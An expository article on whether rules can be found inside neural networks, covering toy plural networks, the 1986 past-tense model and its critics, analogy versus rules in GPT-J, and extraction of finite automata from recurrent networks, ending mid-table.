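# Rules and weights: what can be read from the inside of a neural language model

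## How a rule in a program differs from weights in a network

A neural language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text by doing arithmetic with a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Earlier language programs followed rules that people had written down, so anyone could look up the rule that made a program produce a certain word. Nobody writes rules into a neural model. Instead, a training procedure sets the weights through many small corrections, and a common view in the field is that no single rule can be recognised among them. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, has since produced much evidence on whether this is true.

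### English plurals by rule and by weight

English adds -s to most nouns and -es to some. Three written rules, tried in order, handle the regular cases well enough for an example:

1. If the noun ends in s, x or z, add -es.
2. If the noun ends in ch or sh, add -es.
3. Otherwise, add -s.

The program checks the rules in order and applies the first one whose condition the noun meets. Bus and box get -es from rule 1, church and dish get it from rule 2, and cat, bag, hen and cup get -s from rule 3. A reader can tell without running the program that deleting rule 2 would make it print "churchs" and "dishs" and leave the other six plurals unchanged. A *rule* is an explicit statement that a given result follows whenever a condition holds. A program that processes language by applying such statements to discrete symbols is called rule-based, or symbolic.

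Real programs need longer lists of rules, with exceptions to the exceptions. *An Algorithmic Approach to English Pluralization* points out that -y becomes -ies except after a vowel, yet soliloquy takes -ies even though its y follows a u. The rules are still readable, including their mistakes. A university course page, *Linguistics 581*, gives the -es rule in one line, which inserts an e between a stem ending in x, s or z and a final s. The rule doesn't cover the page's own example, watch/watches, because watch ends in h. Anyone who reads the rule can spot the gap and add ch to the list.

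Now suppose a small network does the same job. It has four input units, and the noun's ending determines which of them are on. A unit has the value 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Four weights connect the units to a single output: +4, +2, −3 and −5. (These numbers are made up; training would produce different ones.) The network adds up the weights of the units that are on. A sum above zero means -es, and anything else means -s.

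| Noun | Units on | Sum | Ending | Sum if the first weight is +2 | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 1, 2 | 6 | -es | 4 | -es |
| box | 1, 3 | 1 | -es | −1 | -s (wrong) |
| church | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | -es | 1 | -es |
| dish | 1, 2, 4 | 1 | -es | −1 | -s (wrong) |
| cat | 1, 4 | −1 | -s | −3 | -s |
| bag | 2, 3 | −1 | -s | −1 | -s |
| hen | 2, 4 | −3 | -s | −3 | -s |
| cup | 3, 4 | −8 | -s | −8 | -s |

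The network gets all eight nouns right, but none of its weights corresponds to a written rule. Lowering the first weight from 4 to 2 changes the sums of five nouns. Box and dish now get -s, while bus and church keep their correct endings, so the change breaks half of rule 1 and half of rule 2. Setting a weight to zero is the nearest thing to deleting a line of a program, but no single deletion removes rule 1 or rule 2 and leaves the rest alone. Without the first weight, the network gets box, church and dish wrong. Without the second it gets only dish wrong, without the third only bag, and without the fourth cat and hen.

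A *weight* is a learned number that sets how strongly one unit affects another; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* defines it in much the same way. An *activation* is the value a unit takes on a particular input. Activations change from noun to noun, while the weights stay fixed after training. The code for the nouns is a *distributed representation*, which spreads each item over several units and uses each unit for several items.

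Distributed coding hides the rules more than the use of numbers does. Liddy's encyclopedia article *Natural Language Processing* (2001) contrasts distributed models with localist ones, where each unit stands for one concept, such as "mammal" or "whale". If the plural network had one unit for each ending, the weight from the x unit would be almost a rule about x.

Anyone can work out how changing a weight will affect a network with only four weights, but they have to calculate the effect for each noun. They can tell what a change to the program will do just by reading it.

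The three rules also describe the network's output for all eight nouns. But if the ending of a ninth noun, waltz, switches on units 1, 3 and 4, the sum is −4 and the network produces "waltzs". The rules give waltzes, which is correct English but doesn't match the network's output. *Fidelity* is how closely an extracted description matches what the network does, whether or not the network is right. The rules' fidelity on these nine nouns is eight out of nine.

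High fidelity shows only that outputs agree. Testing an explanation of the network's internals requires an *intervention*, which means changing an activation or a weight and observing whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. If the first weight were rule 2, lowering it would have spoiled the outputs for *church* and *dish*. It spoiled those for *box* and *dish* instead, so that explanation is wrong.

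### How a transformer language model works

Current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, describes the design in detail.

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer), and works in information about the token's position. Each position's vector then passes through a stack of blocks, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more. The components of each block compute something from the vector and add the result back to it. At any point in the stack, the vector is therefore a running sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier components have added, called the *residual stream*. After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every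 token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Two kinds of component add to the stream. The first is the *attention head*, which carries information from one position to another. Jurafsky and Martin's example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb has to agree with keys and not with the nearer noun, cabinet. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To decide how much position *i* should take from an earlier position *j*, it compares the query of one with the key of the other:

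score(*i*, *j*) = (q*ᵢ* · k*ⱼ*) / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in the original design. The softmax function turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The head then sums the values in those proportions, and a fourth matrix brings the result back to the width of the stream. Textbooks call these proportions "attention weights", which is unfortunate because the model computes them afresh for every text. In the terms defined above, they are activations, and only the four matrices are weights.

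The second kind of component is the *feed-forward layer*, which works on one position at a time:

FFN(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The matrix W₁ forms 2,048 weighted sums of the 512 numbers in the stream, and b₁ shifts each sum by a constant. ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. W₂ then turns the 2,048 results back into 512 numbers, which are added to the stream. Each of the 2,048 values in the middle is a *neuron*. A neuron does roughly what the plural network did. It adds up weighted inputs and responds only when the sum is high enough, but it has 512 inputs and its output can affect all 512 numbers in the stream.

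Each block of the original design, a small model, has eight heads, with about a million weights for attention and two million for the feed-forward layer. The newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives Llama 3.1 405B as an example of a large model, with 405 billion parameters (weights plus added constants). When such a model continues "one box, two" with "boxes", it uses the same matrices that it uses for arithmetic and French. A network may also store more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap, a hypothesis called superposition.

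### Where the contrast comes from

The division between symbolic, statistical and connectionist language processing was familiar by the mid-1990s. (Connectionist is the older word for neural, and the usual one in cognitive science.) Wermter, Riloff and Scheler (1996) used all three terms in the title of *Connectionist, Statistical and Symbolic Approaches to Learning for Natural Language Processing*, a volume they edited that grew out of a 1995 workshop in Montreal. They hoped to bridge areas that people usually discussed separately. Five years later, Liddy used the same three headings and added a fourth for hybrids.

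Her article also compares what each approach produces once its builders have finished. Symbolic work produces rules with detailed conditions, while the conditions in statistical work are superficial or under-specified. For connectionist approaches, she writes, "individual rules typically cannot be recognized". People repeating this claim can easily drop the word "typically". The claim is one item in a list of comparisons, and she cites no experiment for it.

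Steedman wrote in *Connectionist and Symbolic Representations of Language* that training a network can produce representations that are extremely efficient and "correspondingly opaque". But he also thought that simple recurrent networks, as psychologists used them to model language, came close to a familiar symbolic device, a tagger that guesses a word's part of speech from the few words before it. If he was right, a network's weights can be opaque even when a short description fits the network fairly well.

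Hand-written rules were readable, but Hockenmaier (2026) notes in the survey *Natural Language Processing* that systems built purely from them were hard to maintain and extend, and had no principled way to deal with ambiguity. The field gave up these systems for practical reasons and lost their readability as a result.

### Two claims in one

People usually combine two separate claims about networks, that single rules cannot be recognised in a network and that the weights are therefore the only description of it.

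A neural network, as Jurafsky and Martin put it, "can be specified by its weights", since anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run the model. But a complete description need not be the only one. No weight in the plural network is a rule, yet three lines of English predict its answers on eight nouns out of nine. Whether anything similar holds for a network with billions of weights is an empirical question, and the answer could well differ from one behaviour to the next.

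Some evidence also counts against the first claim. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, collects cases where a small part of a network handles a single grammatical construction. Her favourite is from a 2019 study by Bau and colleagues of a translation model that predates the transformer. The model translated "the interested parties" into Spanish as *las partes interesadas*, which is feminine. When the researchers changed one number, the activation of a single neuron, the output became *los partidos interesados*. The article, noun and adjective switched to the masculine gender together, and the result was still correct Spanish, though *partido* means a political party.

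It is unclear how far such cases generalise. Boleda admits that her notion of "near-symbolic" is fuzzy, and most of her evidence concerns English grammar, where written rules had always worked best. She also cites Krzyzanowski and colleagues, who examined the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and found that about 90% of them respond to several unrelated things. Boleda stresses the other 10%, since nothing forced those heads to specialise. These specialised heads seem a fair reason to reject the first claim as a universal statement, but they are much weaker evidence that rules make up most of what a model does. Boleda does not expect language models ever to be complete symbolic systems.

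### Four questions to ask of any rule

The question "Can rules be found in a network?" is too vague to settle, because a finding can succeed in one respect and fail in another. It helps to ask four narrower questions.

Locating a rule in a network means pointing to the weights, neurons or directions that carry it. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers that a vector can contain more or less of. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) studies the choice between "a" and "an" and finds that the relevant sound feature lies along a single direction in the token vectors. The paper notes that this does not show that the model uses the direction when it picks the article. To test that, the researchers built artificial tokens whose vectors differ only along this direction. If the article changes with them, the direction contributes to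 the choice.

*Can the rule be stated?* Stating a rule requires both a condition and an effect, so locating a neuron is not enough. The Spanish neuron's effect is easy to name, but the experiment does not show what condition makes the neuron take one value or the other.

*Can it be changed alone, with the predicted effect?* Deleting rule 2 from the plural program passes this test. Setting any one weight of the plural network to zero fails it, but a finer adjustment can pass. Changing the second weight from +2 to −1 switches church and dish to -s and leaves the other six answers unchanged, though finding that value requires doing the arithmetic. Large models are harder to test because they also have redundant parts. Boleda describes work by Wang and colleagues on a *circuit* in GPT-2 small, a set of units and connections that together carry out one identifiable piece of behaviour. This circuit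 completes "John gave a drink to" with the right name. When the researchers removed some of the heads involved, the circuit still partly worked because back-up heads took over. So a part may have been doing the job even if removing it has little effect.

Rule 2 covers two of the eight nouns. Measuring how much of a network's behaviour a rule covers also requires testing inputs that were not in the network's training data. Jean Berko used a test of this kind in 1958, when she asked people for the plurals of invented nouns such as "wug", which they could not have memorised. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested language models on 30 invented words, in versions for Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The models' accuracy depended more on the size of the language's community than on the complexity of its grammar. A written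 plural rule works equally well however many people speak the language, so a rule that accounts for a model's English plurals may account for much less of its Catalan.

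## The 1986 model of the English past tense

The English past tense seems easy to describe with a written rule. Most verbs add -ed, which speakers pronounce as t in walked, as d in jogged and as a separate syllable in melted, depending on the last sound of the verb. About 180 verbs, such as go and sing, are irregular. Young children usually get the common irregular verbs right at first, then start to say "comed" and "goed" before settling on the adult forms. Since they probably didn't copy "goed" from adults, many researchers took the mistake as evidence that children learn a rule and then apply it too widely.

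In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland described a neural network that goes through the same stages, though nobody had given it a rule about -ed.

### How a verb becomes a pattern of units

The network receives a verb as a set of units that are on or off, with no order among them. With one unit for each sound, pit and tip would turn on the same units. Rumelhart and McClelland started from a scheme that Wayne Wickelgren proposed in 1969, which splits a word into overlapping groups of three sounds that they called Wickelphones. The word came, with the sounds k, A and m, becomes #kA, kAm and Am#, where A is the vowel and # marks the edge of the word.

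English has about 35 sounds, so there are more than 42,000 possible triples. A network with an input unit and an output unit for each triple would need about two billion weights. Triples are also too specific, because what a network learned about kAm in came would not carry over to gAm in game.

They therefore described each sound by four phonetic features and let each unit stand for three features, one from each of three consecutive sounds. For example, one unit switches on for any word containing a sound made at the back of the mouth, then a vowel, then a sound made at the front, such as "came" or "game". Of 1,210 possible combinations they kept 460, and each Wickelphone switches on 16 of these. They also deliberately blurred the code by switching on, along with each of the 16 units, most of the units that shared its middle feature and one of its outer features. This made the patterns for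 similar words overlap more, so that whatever the network learned about one verb would affect others like it.

### One layer of weights

The network has 460 input units for the stem and 460 output units for the past tense, with a weight from every input unit to every output unit. That makes 211,600 weights. Like the plural network, output unit *i* adds up the weights from the active input units:

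net*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* a*ⱼ*w*ᵢⱼ*

Here a*ⱼ* is the activation of input unit *j*. The output unit then comes on with probability

p*ᵢ* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net*ᵢ* − θ*ᵢ*)/T))

The threshold θ*ᵢ* is the sum at which the unit comes on half the time. The constant T sets how random the units are.

All the weights start at zero. On each training step, the program feeds in a stem and compares every output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit is right, nothing changes. If it is off and should be on, the program raises the weight to it from every active input unit by 1 and lowers its threshold by 1. If it is on and should be off, the program makes the opposite changes.

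Pater (2018), in *Generative linguistics and neural networks at 60*, traces this procedure to Frank Rosenblatt's work of the late 1950s. The procedure finds a working set of weights for a single layer whenever one exists, but for some tasks none exists. In Pater's example, a single layer cannot pick out objects that are black or star-shaped but not both, unless it has an extra input unit for black stars. The units for three features in a row are extra units of this kind. So Rumelhart and McClelland built part of the solution into the coding scheme by hand, before any learning began.

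The active output units rarely match a word exactly. A separate decoding program looks for strings of sounds that account for the active units and gives each string a strength between 0 and 1.

### Training and results

Rumelhart and McClelland used 506 verbs. For the first ten rounds they trained the network on only the ten most frequent, eight of which are irregular. Then they added 410 more, 334 of them regular, and ran another 190 rounds. They kept the remaining 86 verbs for testing.

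The network soon did well on the first ten verbs. When the 410 new ones arrived in round 11, its performance on the irregular verbs dropped, and until about round 30 forms like "gived" were stronger than forms like "gave". The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 training verbs. Children go through the same sequence, but the network's drop begins exactly when the training list changes. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that their schedule made the growth of a child's vocabulary look more abrupt than it is.

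On the 86 new verbs the network got over 90% of the output units right, but guessing would get half of them right. A harder test let it produce any string of sounds and counted every candidate with a strength of at least 0.2 as a response. The 72 regular verbs in this group came out as follows:

| Responses to a new regular verb | Verbs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 | |
| The correct form and a wrong one | 12 | mail: "mailed", "membled" |
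| Only wrong forms | 6 | type: "typted" |
| No response | 6 | jump, pump |

The network never gave a verb the wrong one of the three -ed endings. It added -ed to most of the 14 irregular verbs that were not in its training data too, as in "catched" and "digged", but it correctly produced "wept" and "clung".

### Why no weight is the -ed rule

A new verb gets -ed because many of its input units each add a little activation to the output units for a final t or d. The same input units also have weights that help keep the stem intact, and others that help turn sing into sang. This is hard to see in 211,600 weights, so Rumelhart and McClelland also built a version with eight input units and eight output units.

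Every pattern in the small network turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap 7 and 8, so that 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. They trained the network once on 18 patterns that all followed the rule, and once with a single exception, 1-4-7, which had to stay 1-4-7. Rumelhart and McClelland printed the resulting weights. These are the ones that lead to output unit 7:

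| From input unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | −50 | 51 |
| One exception | 71 | −28 | −29 | 70 | −28 | −28 | −92 | 106 |

Without the exception, the swap is easy to find in four of the weights. Input 7 turns output 7 off and output 8 on, and input 8 does the reverse.

When the exception is included, all eight weights in the row matter. For 1-4-7, the sum is 71 + 70 − 92 = 49, so output 7 comes on, as the exception requires. For the regular pattern 1-5-7, the sum is 71 − 28 − 92 = −49, so the unit stays off.

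Suppose someone tries to delete the rule by zeroing the weight from input 7. In the first network, this leaves output 7 to chance for all nine patterns that contain a 7. In the second, output 7 comes on by mistake for 1-5-7, 1-6-7, 2-4-7 and 3-4-7, which each share a unit besides 7 with the exception. The other four regular patterns still come out right, although the written rule doesn't distinguish between these two groups.

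One exception among 18 patterns was enough to spread the swap over the whole row. The verb network had to fit 84 irregular verbs out of 420, and its code overlaps far more. Rumelhart and McClelland write that its weights do not represent the irregular verbs "in any separable way".

### Pinker and Prince's objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a long critique, *On Language and Connectionism*. They accepted that the network was an impressive demonstration but denied that it was an accurate model of children. They counted 24 failures among the 72 new regular verbs. This count is strict, since it includes mail, for which "mailed" passed the threshold along with "membled". On a more generous count, the network still gave no right answer for 12 verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that young children gave the regular form for only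 51% of the invented verbs in Berko's experiment. Pinker and Prince answered that children grow up, and that no adult has trouble forming the past tense of soak, a verb for which the network gave no response.

The critique's most important argument is that these failures occur because the network has no variable for a verb's stem. The written rule has one, so it can add an ending to any stem, whatever the stem sounds like. The network has only links from particular sound features to other sound features. If a new verb shares too few features with the training verbs, or shares them with verbs that favor different answers, the network may not activate any answer strongly enough to produce it.

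Other objections concern the coding. The Australian language Oykangand has the words *albal*, "straight", and *albalbal*, "ramrod straight", which break up into the same set of Wickelphones. The network could also learn to reverse words, turning *pit* into *tip*, as easily as it learns to copy them, though no human language forms words this way.

Sound alone is not enough to predict the past tense. Ring and wring sound the same, but their past tenses are rang and wrung. A baseball player whose fly ball was caught "flied out", not "flew out", because this verb comes from the noun fly. The network also cannot connect the three sounds of -ed with the matching three sounds of the plural in hawks, dogs and hoses. Pinker and Prince explain both sets with the same general rules of English pronunciation, whereas separate networks for verbs and nouns would each have to learn the pattern.

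They also questioned what the childlike mistakes prove. They sketched a rule-learning program that compares walk with walked and forms the candidate rule "add t after k". After seeing pace and paced, it forms a similar candidate and merges the two into a broader rule. Each new example strengthens a candidate rule, and the candidates compete to produce the past tense. Such a program could get an irregular verb right at first and then regularise it as the -ed rule gained strength. The sequence of mistakes therefore doesn't show whether a learner uses rules, which removes much of the support for Rumelhart and McClelland's larger claim.

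### Replies and later networks

The problems with Wickelphones are specific to the 1986 network. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) tested a modern network that reads a stem and produces its past tense one sound at a time, so it needs no triples. They found that it avoids most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms. A year later, in *Are We There Yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater trained the same kind of network repeatedly and compared its answers on invented verbs with people's. The match varied between training runs, and even the combined results fitted people's answers less well than an older rule-based program did. Modern networks can therefore inflect verbs well, but it is less clear that they do it the way people do.

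In *Analyzing a connectionist model as a system of soft rules*, McMillan and Smolensky replied differently, by trying to turn the original network into rules. They sorted the verbs into eight irregular and three regular classes. For each class, they trained a separate set of weights to produce the right past tense for verbs in that class and contribute nothing for the others. Then they added the 11 sets together. To score the results, they subtracted two error rates from 1: the share of required output units that stayed off and the share of other output units that came on. The original network scored 0.95. The summed weights scored 0.87, which is high enough for the decoding program to produce the correct form consistently.

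They also tried multiplying each set by a constant, choosing constants that brought the total as close as possible to the original weights. This version scored only 0.52. They explain that many different sets of weights give the same past tenses, and that ordinary training finds just one of them. Eleven rule-like parts can therefore do most of what the network does, but the experiment gives no evidence that the original weights consist of those parts.

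Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won the debate. They were more confident that it had drawn attention to the role the statistics of language play in how people learn and process it.

### Three views of rules in a network

Rumelhart and McClelland regarded rules as descriptions. They borrowed a comparison with a honeycomb, whose regular shape forms when balls of wax press against one another. A rule can describe the shape, but the process that makes it contains no statement of the rule.

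Smolensky developed this into a general account in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (1987) and expanded it in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). He called it subsymbolic because single units stand for something finer than the concepts people can name. In his account, exact predictions have to come from the units and weights, while rules give an approximation on a larger scale, much as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. He made an exception for rules that people follow consciously, such as memorised instructions, which he expected a symbolic program to describe quite precisely.

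Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn drew the opposite conclusion in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They started from the fact that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Symbolic theories explain this easily, since both sentences contain the same parts in different positions. A network might be able to handle one and not the other. If someone builds a network that has to handle both, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued, it will do so by implementing a symbolic system, and the weights will matter to psychology about as much as the wiring of a computer matters to someone studying its software. (Smolensky later tried to meet this challenge with tensor product representations, which encode symbols and their positions as vectors.)

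These two views disagree about whether a description in rules is exact. As Pinker and Prince point out, nobody calls a program an approximate description of what a computer does. They add that if a network implements rules, some of its states should correspond to steps in applying them, and damage to one part should remove one component of the system. The 1986 network doesn't behave like that, but this is little evidence about other networks.

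Pinker and Prince argued for two mechanisms. Regular forms come from a rule that applies to any verb by default. Speakers memorise irregular forms, and a memorised form blocks the rule. Memorisation would explain why the ten most frequent English verbs are all irregular, and why many other irregular verbs come in families that sound alike, such as blow, grow and throw, since frequent words and similar words are easier to remember. On this view, a network of associations may be a fair model of irregular verbs but not of regular ones.

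### Rule or analogy in a language model

The past tense is a poor test of these views because rules and analogies usually give the same answer for regular verbs. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied a less regular part of English, the nouns formed by adding -ity or -ness to adjectives. Adjectives in -able strongly favour -ity (availability), and those in -ish take -ness (selfishness). Adjectives in -ive and -ous can take either suffix.

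They tested GPT-J, an older language model whose training text is public. This let them train two much simpler models on the adjectives and nouns in that text. The first learns rules such as "add -ity after -tive", each with a level of confidence, and applies the rule with the highest confidence that fits. The second stores the words and compares a new adjective with them, giving more weight to similar ones. Each model had two versions, one that counted each different word once (types) and one that counted every occurrence (tokens).

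For each of the four endings, the researchers invented 50 adjectives that never occur in the training text. They took the noun to which GPT-J gave the higher probability as its answer, and averaged the results over 12 ways of wording the prompt. The table gives the share of answers that each simple model predicted correctly:

| Adjective ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
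|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The models' predictions differ for the invented adjective "pepulative". Both rule models predict -ity, the output of their most confident rule. The analogy model that counts occurrences predicts -ness, because pepulative resembles manipulative, and manipulativeness occurs 1,544 times in the training text, compared with 26 for manipulativity. GPT-J also preferred -ness.

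In Hofmann and colleagues' table for the variable endings, the analogy model leads the better rule model by 2.6 percentage points for -ive, which is not a statistically significant difference, and by 4.6 for -ous. They call the analogy model a much better match, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The analogy model gets about three answers in ten wrong, while guessing would get five wrong. A rule program with different rules might do better than the one they tested.

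Their results on real words are harder to reconcile with rules. Across 48,995 adjectives from the training text, GPT-J preferred the noun that was more common in that text 89.5% of the time. The figure was still 84.2% for adjectives in -ive, where the ending alone is a poor guide to the noun, so GPT-J must have stored a lot about individual words. Its preferences also depended on how often a noun occurred, even when the noun was regular. If GPT-J formed regular nouns by a rule and stored only the irregular ones, as Pinker and Prince proposed for people, the frequency of a single regular noun should not affect its preferences. But GPT-J may not work as people do. Hofmann and colleagues found that people generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern, while GPT-J generalises from the number of occurrences.

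All of these tests compare outputs, so they measure fidelity but cannot locate anything inside GPT-J. More is known about the inside of the 1986 network. The rule "add -ed" is easy to state and correctly predicts the network's only response for 55 of the 86 new verbs, including cases where that response was an error like "catched". But nobody has found a separate group of weights that carries the rule, and in the eight-unit version a single exception made it impossible to delete the rule cleanly.

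## Extracting finite automata from recurrent networks

Unlike the 1986 network, which took in a whole verb at once, a recurrent network takes in a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol, it computes a new state vector, a list of numbers, from the symbol and the previous state vector. Because this vector must contain everything the network retains about the earlier part of the sequence, researchers could look for rules in the activations instead of the weights.

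They hoped to find a finite automaton, which is a fixed set of states with one arrow leading out of each state for each symbol. To test a string, a person begins at the start state, follows one arrow per symbol and checks whether the last state is an accepting one. This automaton accepts every string of 0s and 1s that never contains 000, and its start state is A:

| State | String so far | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepts? |
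|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No 0 at the end | B | A | Yes |
| B | One 0 at the end | C | A | Yes |
| C | Two 0s at the end | D | A | Yes |
| D | Contains 000 | D | D | No |

Every arrow is a written rule, such as "in state C, a 0 leads to state D". The effect of changing an arrow is easy to predict. For example, if the 0 arrow from C led back to C, the automaton would accept every string.

### Recovering the automaton for 000

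In the early 1990s, Giles, Miller and colleagues trained a network with four state neurons on this language, as they describe in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*. The network computes each neuron's next value like this:

s*ᵢ*(t+1) = g(Σ*ⱼₖ* W*ᵢⱼₖ* s*ⱼ*(t) x*ₖ*(t))

Here s*ⱼ*(t) is the value of state neuron *j* after *t* symbols, and g maps each sum to a value between 0 and 1. Only one input x*ₖ* is on at each step, so the network in effect has one set of 16 weights for the symbol 0, another for 1 and a third for a symbol that marks the end of the string. One of the four neurons also serves as the output. Training adjusts the weights until that neuron is on after acceptable strings and off after other strings.

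When Omlin and Giles (1996) plotted the state vectors of a four-neuron network trained on the same language, the points fell into clusters. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, they treat these clusters as the states of an automaton and recover it in five steps:

1. Divide each neuron's range into *q* equal intervals. With *N* neurons this makes *q*ᴺ regions.
2. Start in the region that holds the initial state vector. Feed in each symbol and record which region the network moves to.
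3. Repeat this for every new region, continuing from the first vector that landed there.
4. Stop when every region visited has an arrow for each symbol. Regions where the output neuron is above 0.5 become accepting states.
5. Merge any states that give the same answers for every possible continuation of the string.

They illustrate the steps with a network of two neurons, each with its range divided into three intervals, which makes nine regions. The search reaches six of them. The string 01 leads to a region other than the starting one, but a 1 resets the count of 0s to zero, so the two regions give the same answers from then on and step 5 merges them. Merging all such regions leaves the automaton in the table.

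Giles and colleagues also ran the extraction repeatedly while their network was still learning. The number of states started small, rose, and then settled at four, whichever value of *q* they used.

### Correct automata and faithful ones

For a harder test, Giles and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 strings from a randomly generated ten-state automaton, which they did not look at until they had extracted an automaton from the networks. The extracted automaton matched the original exactly, although the networks themselves still made a few mistakes, usually on less than 1% of the strings of up to 15 symbols.

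Omlin and Giles measured this gap with another random ten-state automaton. They trained 25 networks on each of several training sets, and from each network they kept the smallest automaton that classified all its training strings correctly. These are the average error rates on random strings of 1,000 symbols:

| Training strings | Network | Extracted automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% |
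| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% |

The network's state vectors drift over a long string until some of them end up in the wrong region. An automaton can't drift because its states are discrete, so it recognises the language more accurately than the network. This also makes it an imperfect description of the network. If the network is wrong on 4.59% of strings and the automaton on 0.02%, they must disagree on at least 4.57%.

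Dividing every neuron's range also quickly becomes impractical, since 50 neurons with two intervals each make about a quadrillion regions. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) instead used k-means, a standard method that sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters. They ran 130 extractions for each of the seven small test languages that Masaru Tomita devised in 1982, including the 000 language. On average, 75% of the extractions produced an automaton that made no errors on the test strings. Many of the failures came from choosing too few clusters.

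Kolen objected in 1994 that two nearby state vectors can move apart as more symbols arrive. Vectors from one cluster may then go to different clusters on the same symbol, so the extracted rule looks random although the network is deterministic. Wang and colleagues replied by training networks from ten random initial state vectors, which made little difference as long as there were enough clusters. This is good evidence for small networks on simple languages. However, when a cluster led to two clusters on the same symbol, their procedure kept only the more frequent transition, which would hide the problem Kolen described.

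### Word categories and the statistics of the text

In 1998, Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues applied clustering to English in *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks*. They took 106 short sentences from a primary school reader of about 1950 and replaced each word with its category, such as noun or verb. They then trained an Elman network, a simple recurrent design from 1990, to predict the next category. For comparison, they also made predictions from plain counts of which category follows the previous one or two. All the scores are for the training text:

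| Predictor | Correct |
|---|---|
| Elman network with nine hidden units | 69% |
| Extracted automaton, 8 states | 54% |
| Extracted automaton, 18 states | 60% |
| Counts, previous category only | 48% |
| Counts, previous two categories | 62% |

The eight-state automaton is small enough to read. It enters three of its states after a noun, and these differ in how far into the sentence the noun usually comes. But the 18-state automaton has 62 transitions and does slightly worse than 42 rules taken directly from the counts. Schellhammer and colleagues scored the automata against the text, not the network's predictions, so we don't know how closely the automata match the network.

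That result fits an objection Thornton (1994) raised in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, a University of Sussex report. Jeffrey Elman trained a network to predict words, clustered its hidden vectors and found groups that matched grammatical and semantic categories. Many people saw this as a first link between a network's activations and the symbols of linguistics. Finch and Chater then obtained much the same groups without a network. They counted which words occurred within two places of each common word in a large collection of online discussions, and clustered the words whose neighbours were similar. Thornton concluded that the clusters mainly describe the text a network learned from.

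The objection is strong against anyone who finds noun and verb clusters and infers that the network applies rules about nouns and verbs. It is weaker against the claim that the network has picked up these statistics, which Finch and Chater held and which is also a fact about the network. It has little force where an extraction reveals behaviour that contradicts the training examples.

### Learning an automaton by queries

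Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) found many cases of this kind with the method they describe in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. The method uses L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an automaton from a teacher. The teacher must classify any string it is given and judge whether a proposed automaton is right. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies. Weiss and colleagues used the trained network as the teacher.

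For the 000 language, L\* might first propose an automaton that accepts everything, and get back the counterexample 000. It then tests beginnings of strings with different endings:

| Beginning | Add nothing | Add 0 | Add 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject |
| 01 | accept | accept | accept |

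Beginnings with different rows must lead to different states, so the automaton has at least four. The row for 01 matches the row for the empty string, so a 1 after a single 0 leads back to the start state. Filling in the other arrows the same way gives the automaton for 000.

Running the network on a string is enough to classify it, but a whole automaton cannot be checked this way because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues therefore keep a rough map of the network's state vectors, which begins as a single region. Their program explores the map and the proposed automaton in parallel until they disagree, then runs the string in question through the network. If the automaton misclassified the string, it is a counterexample. If the map was too coarse, the program splits a region and starts again. It stops when the map and the automaton agree or when time runs out. Even full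 agreement does not prove that the automaton matches the network on every string.

They tried this on GRUs and LSTMs, two recurrent designs that were in wide use at the time:

| Language the network learned | States extracted | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita's seven languages | 5 or fewer | Target automaton recovered in under 2 seconds |
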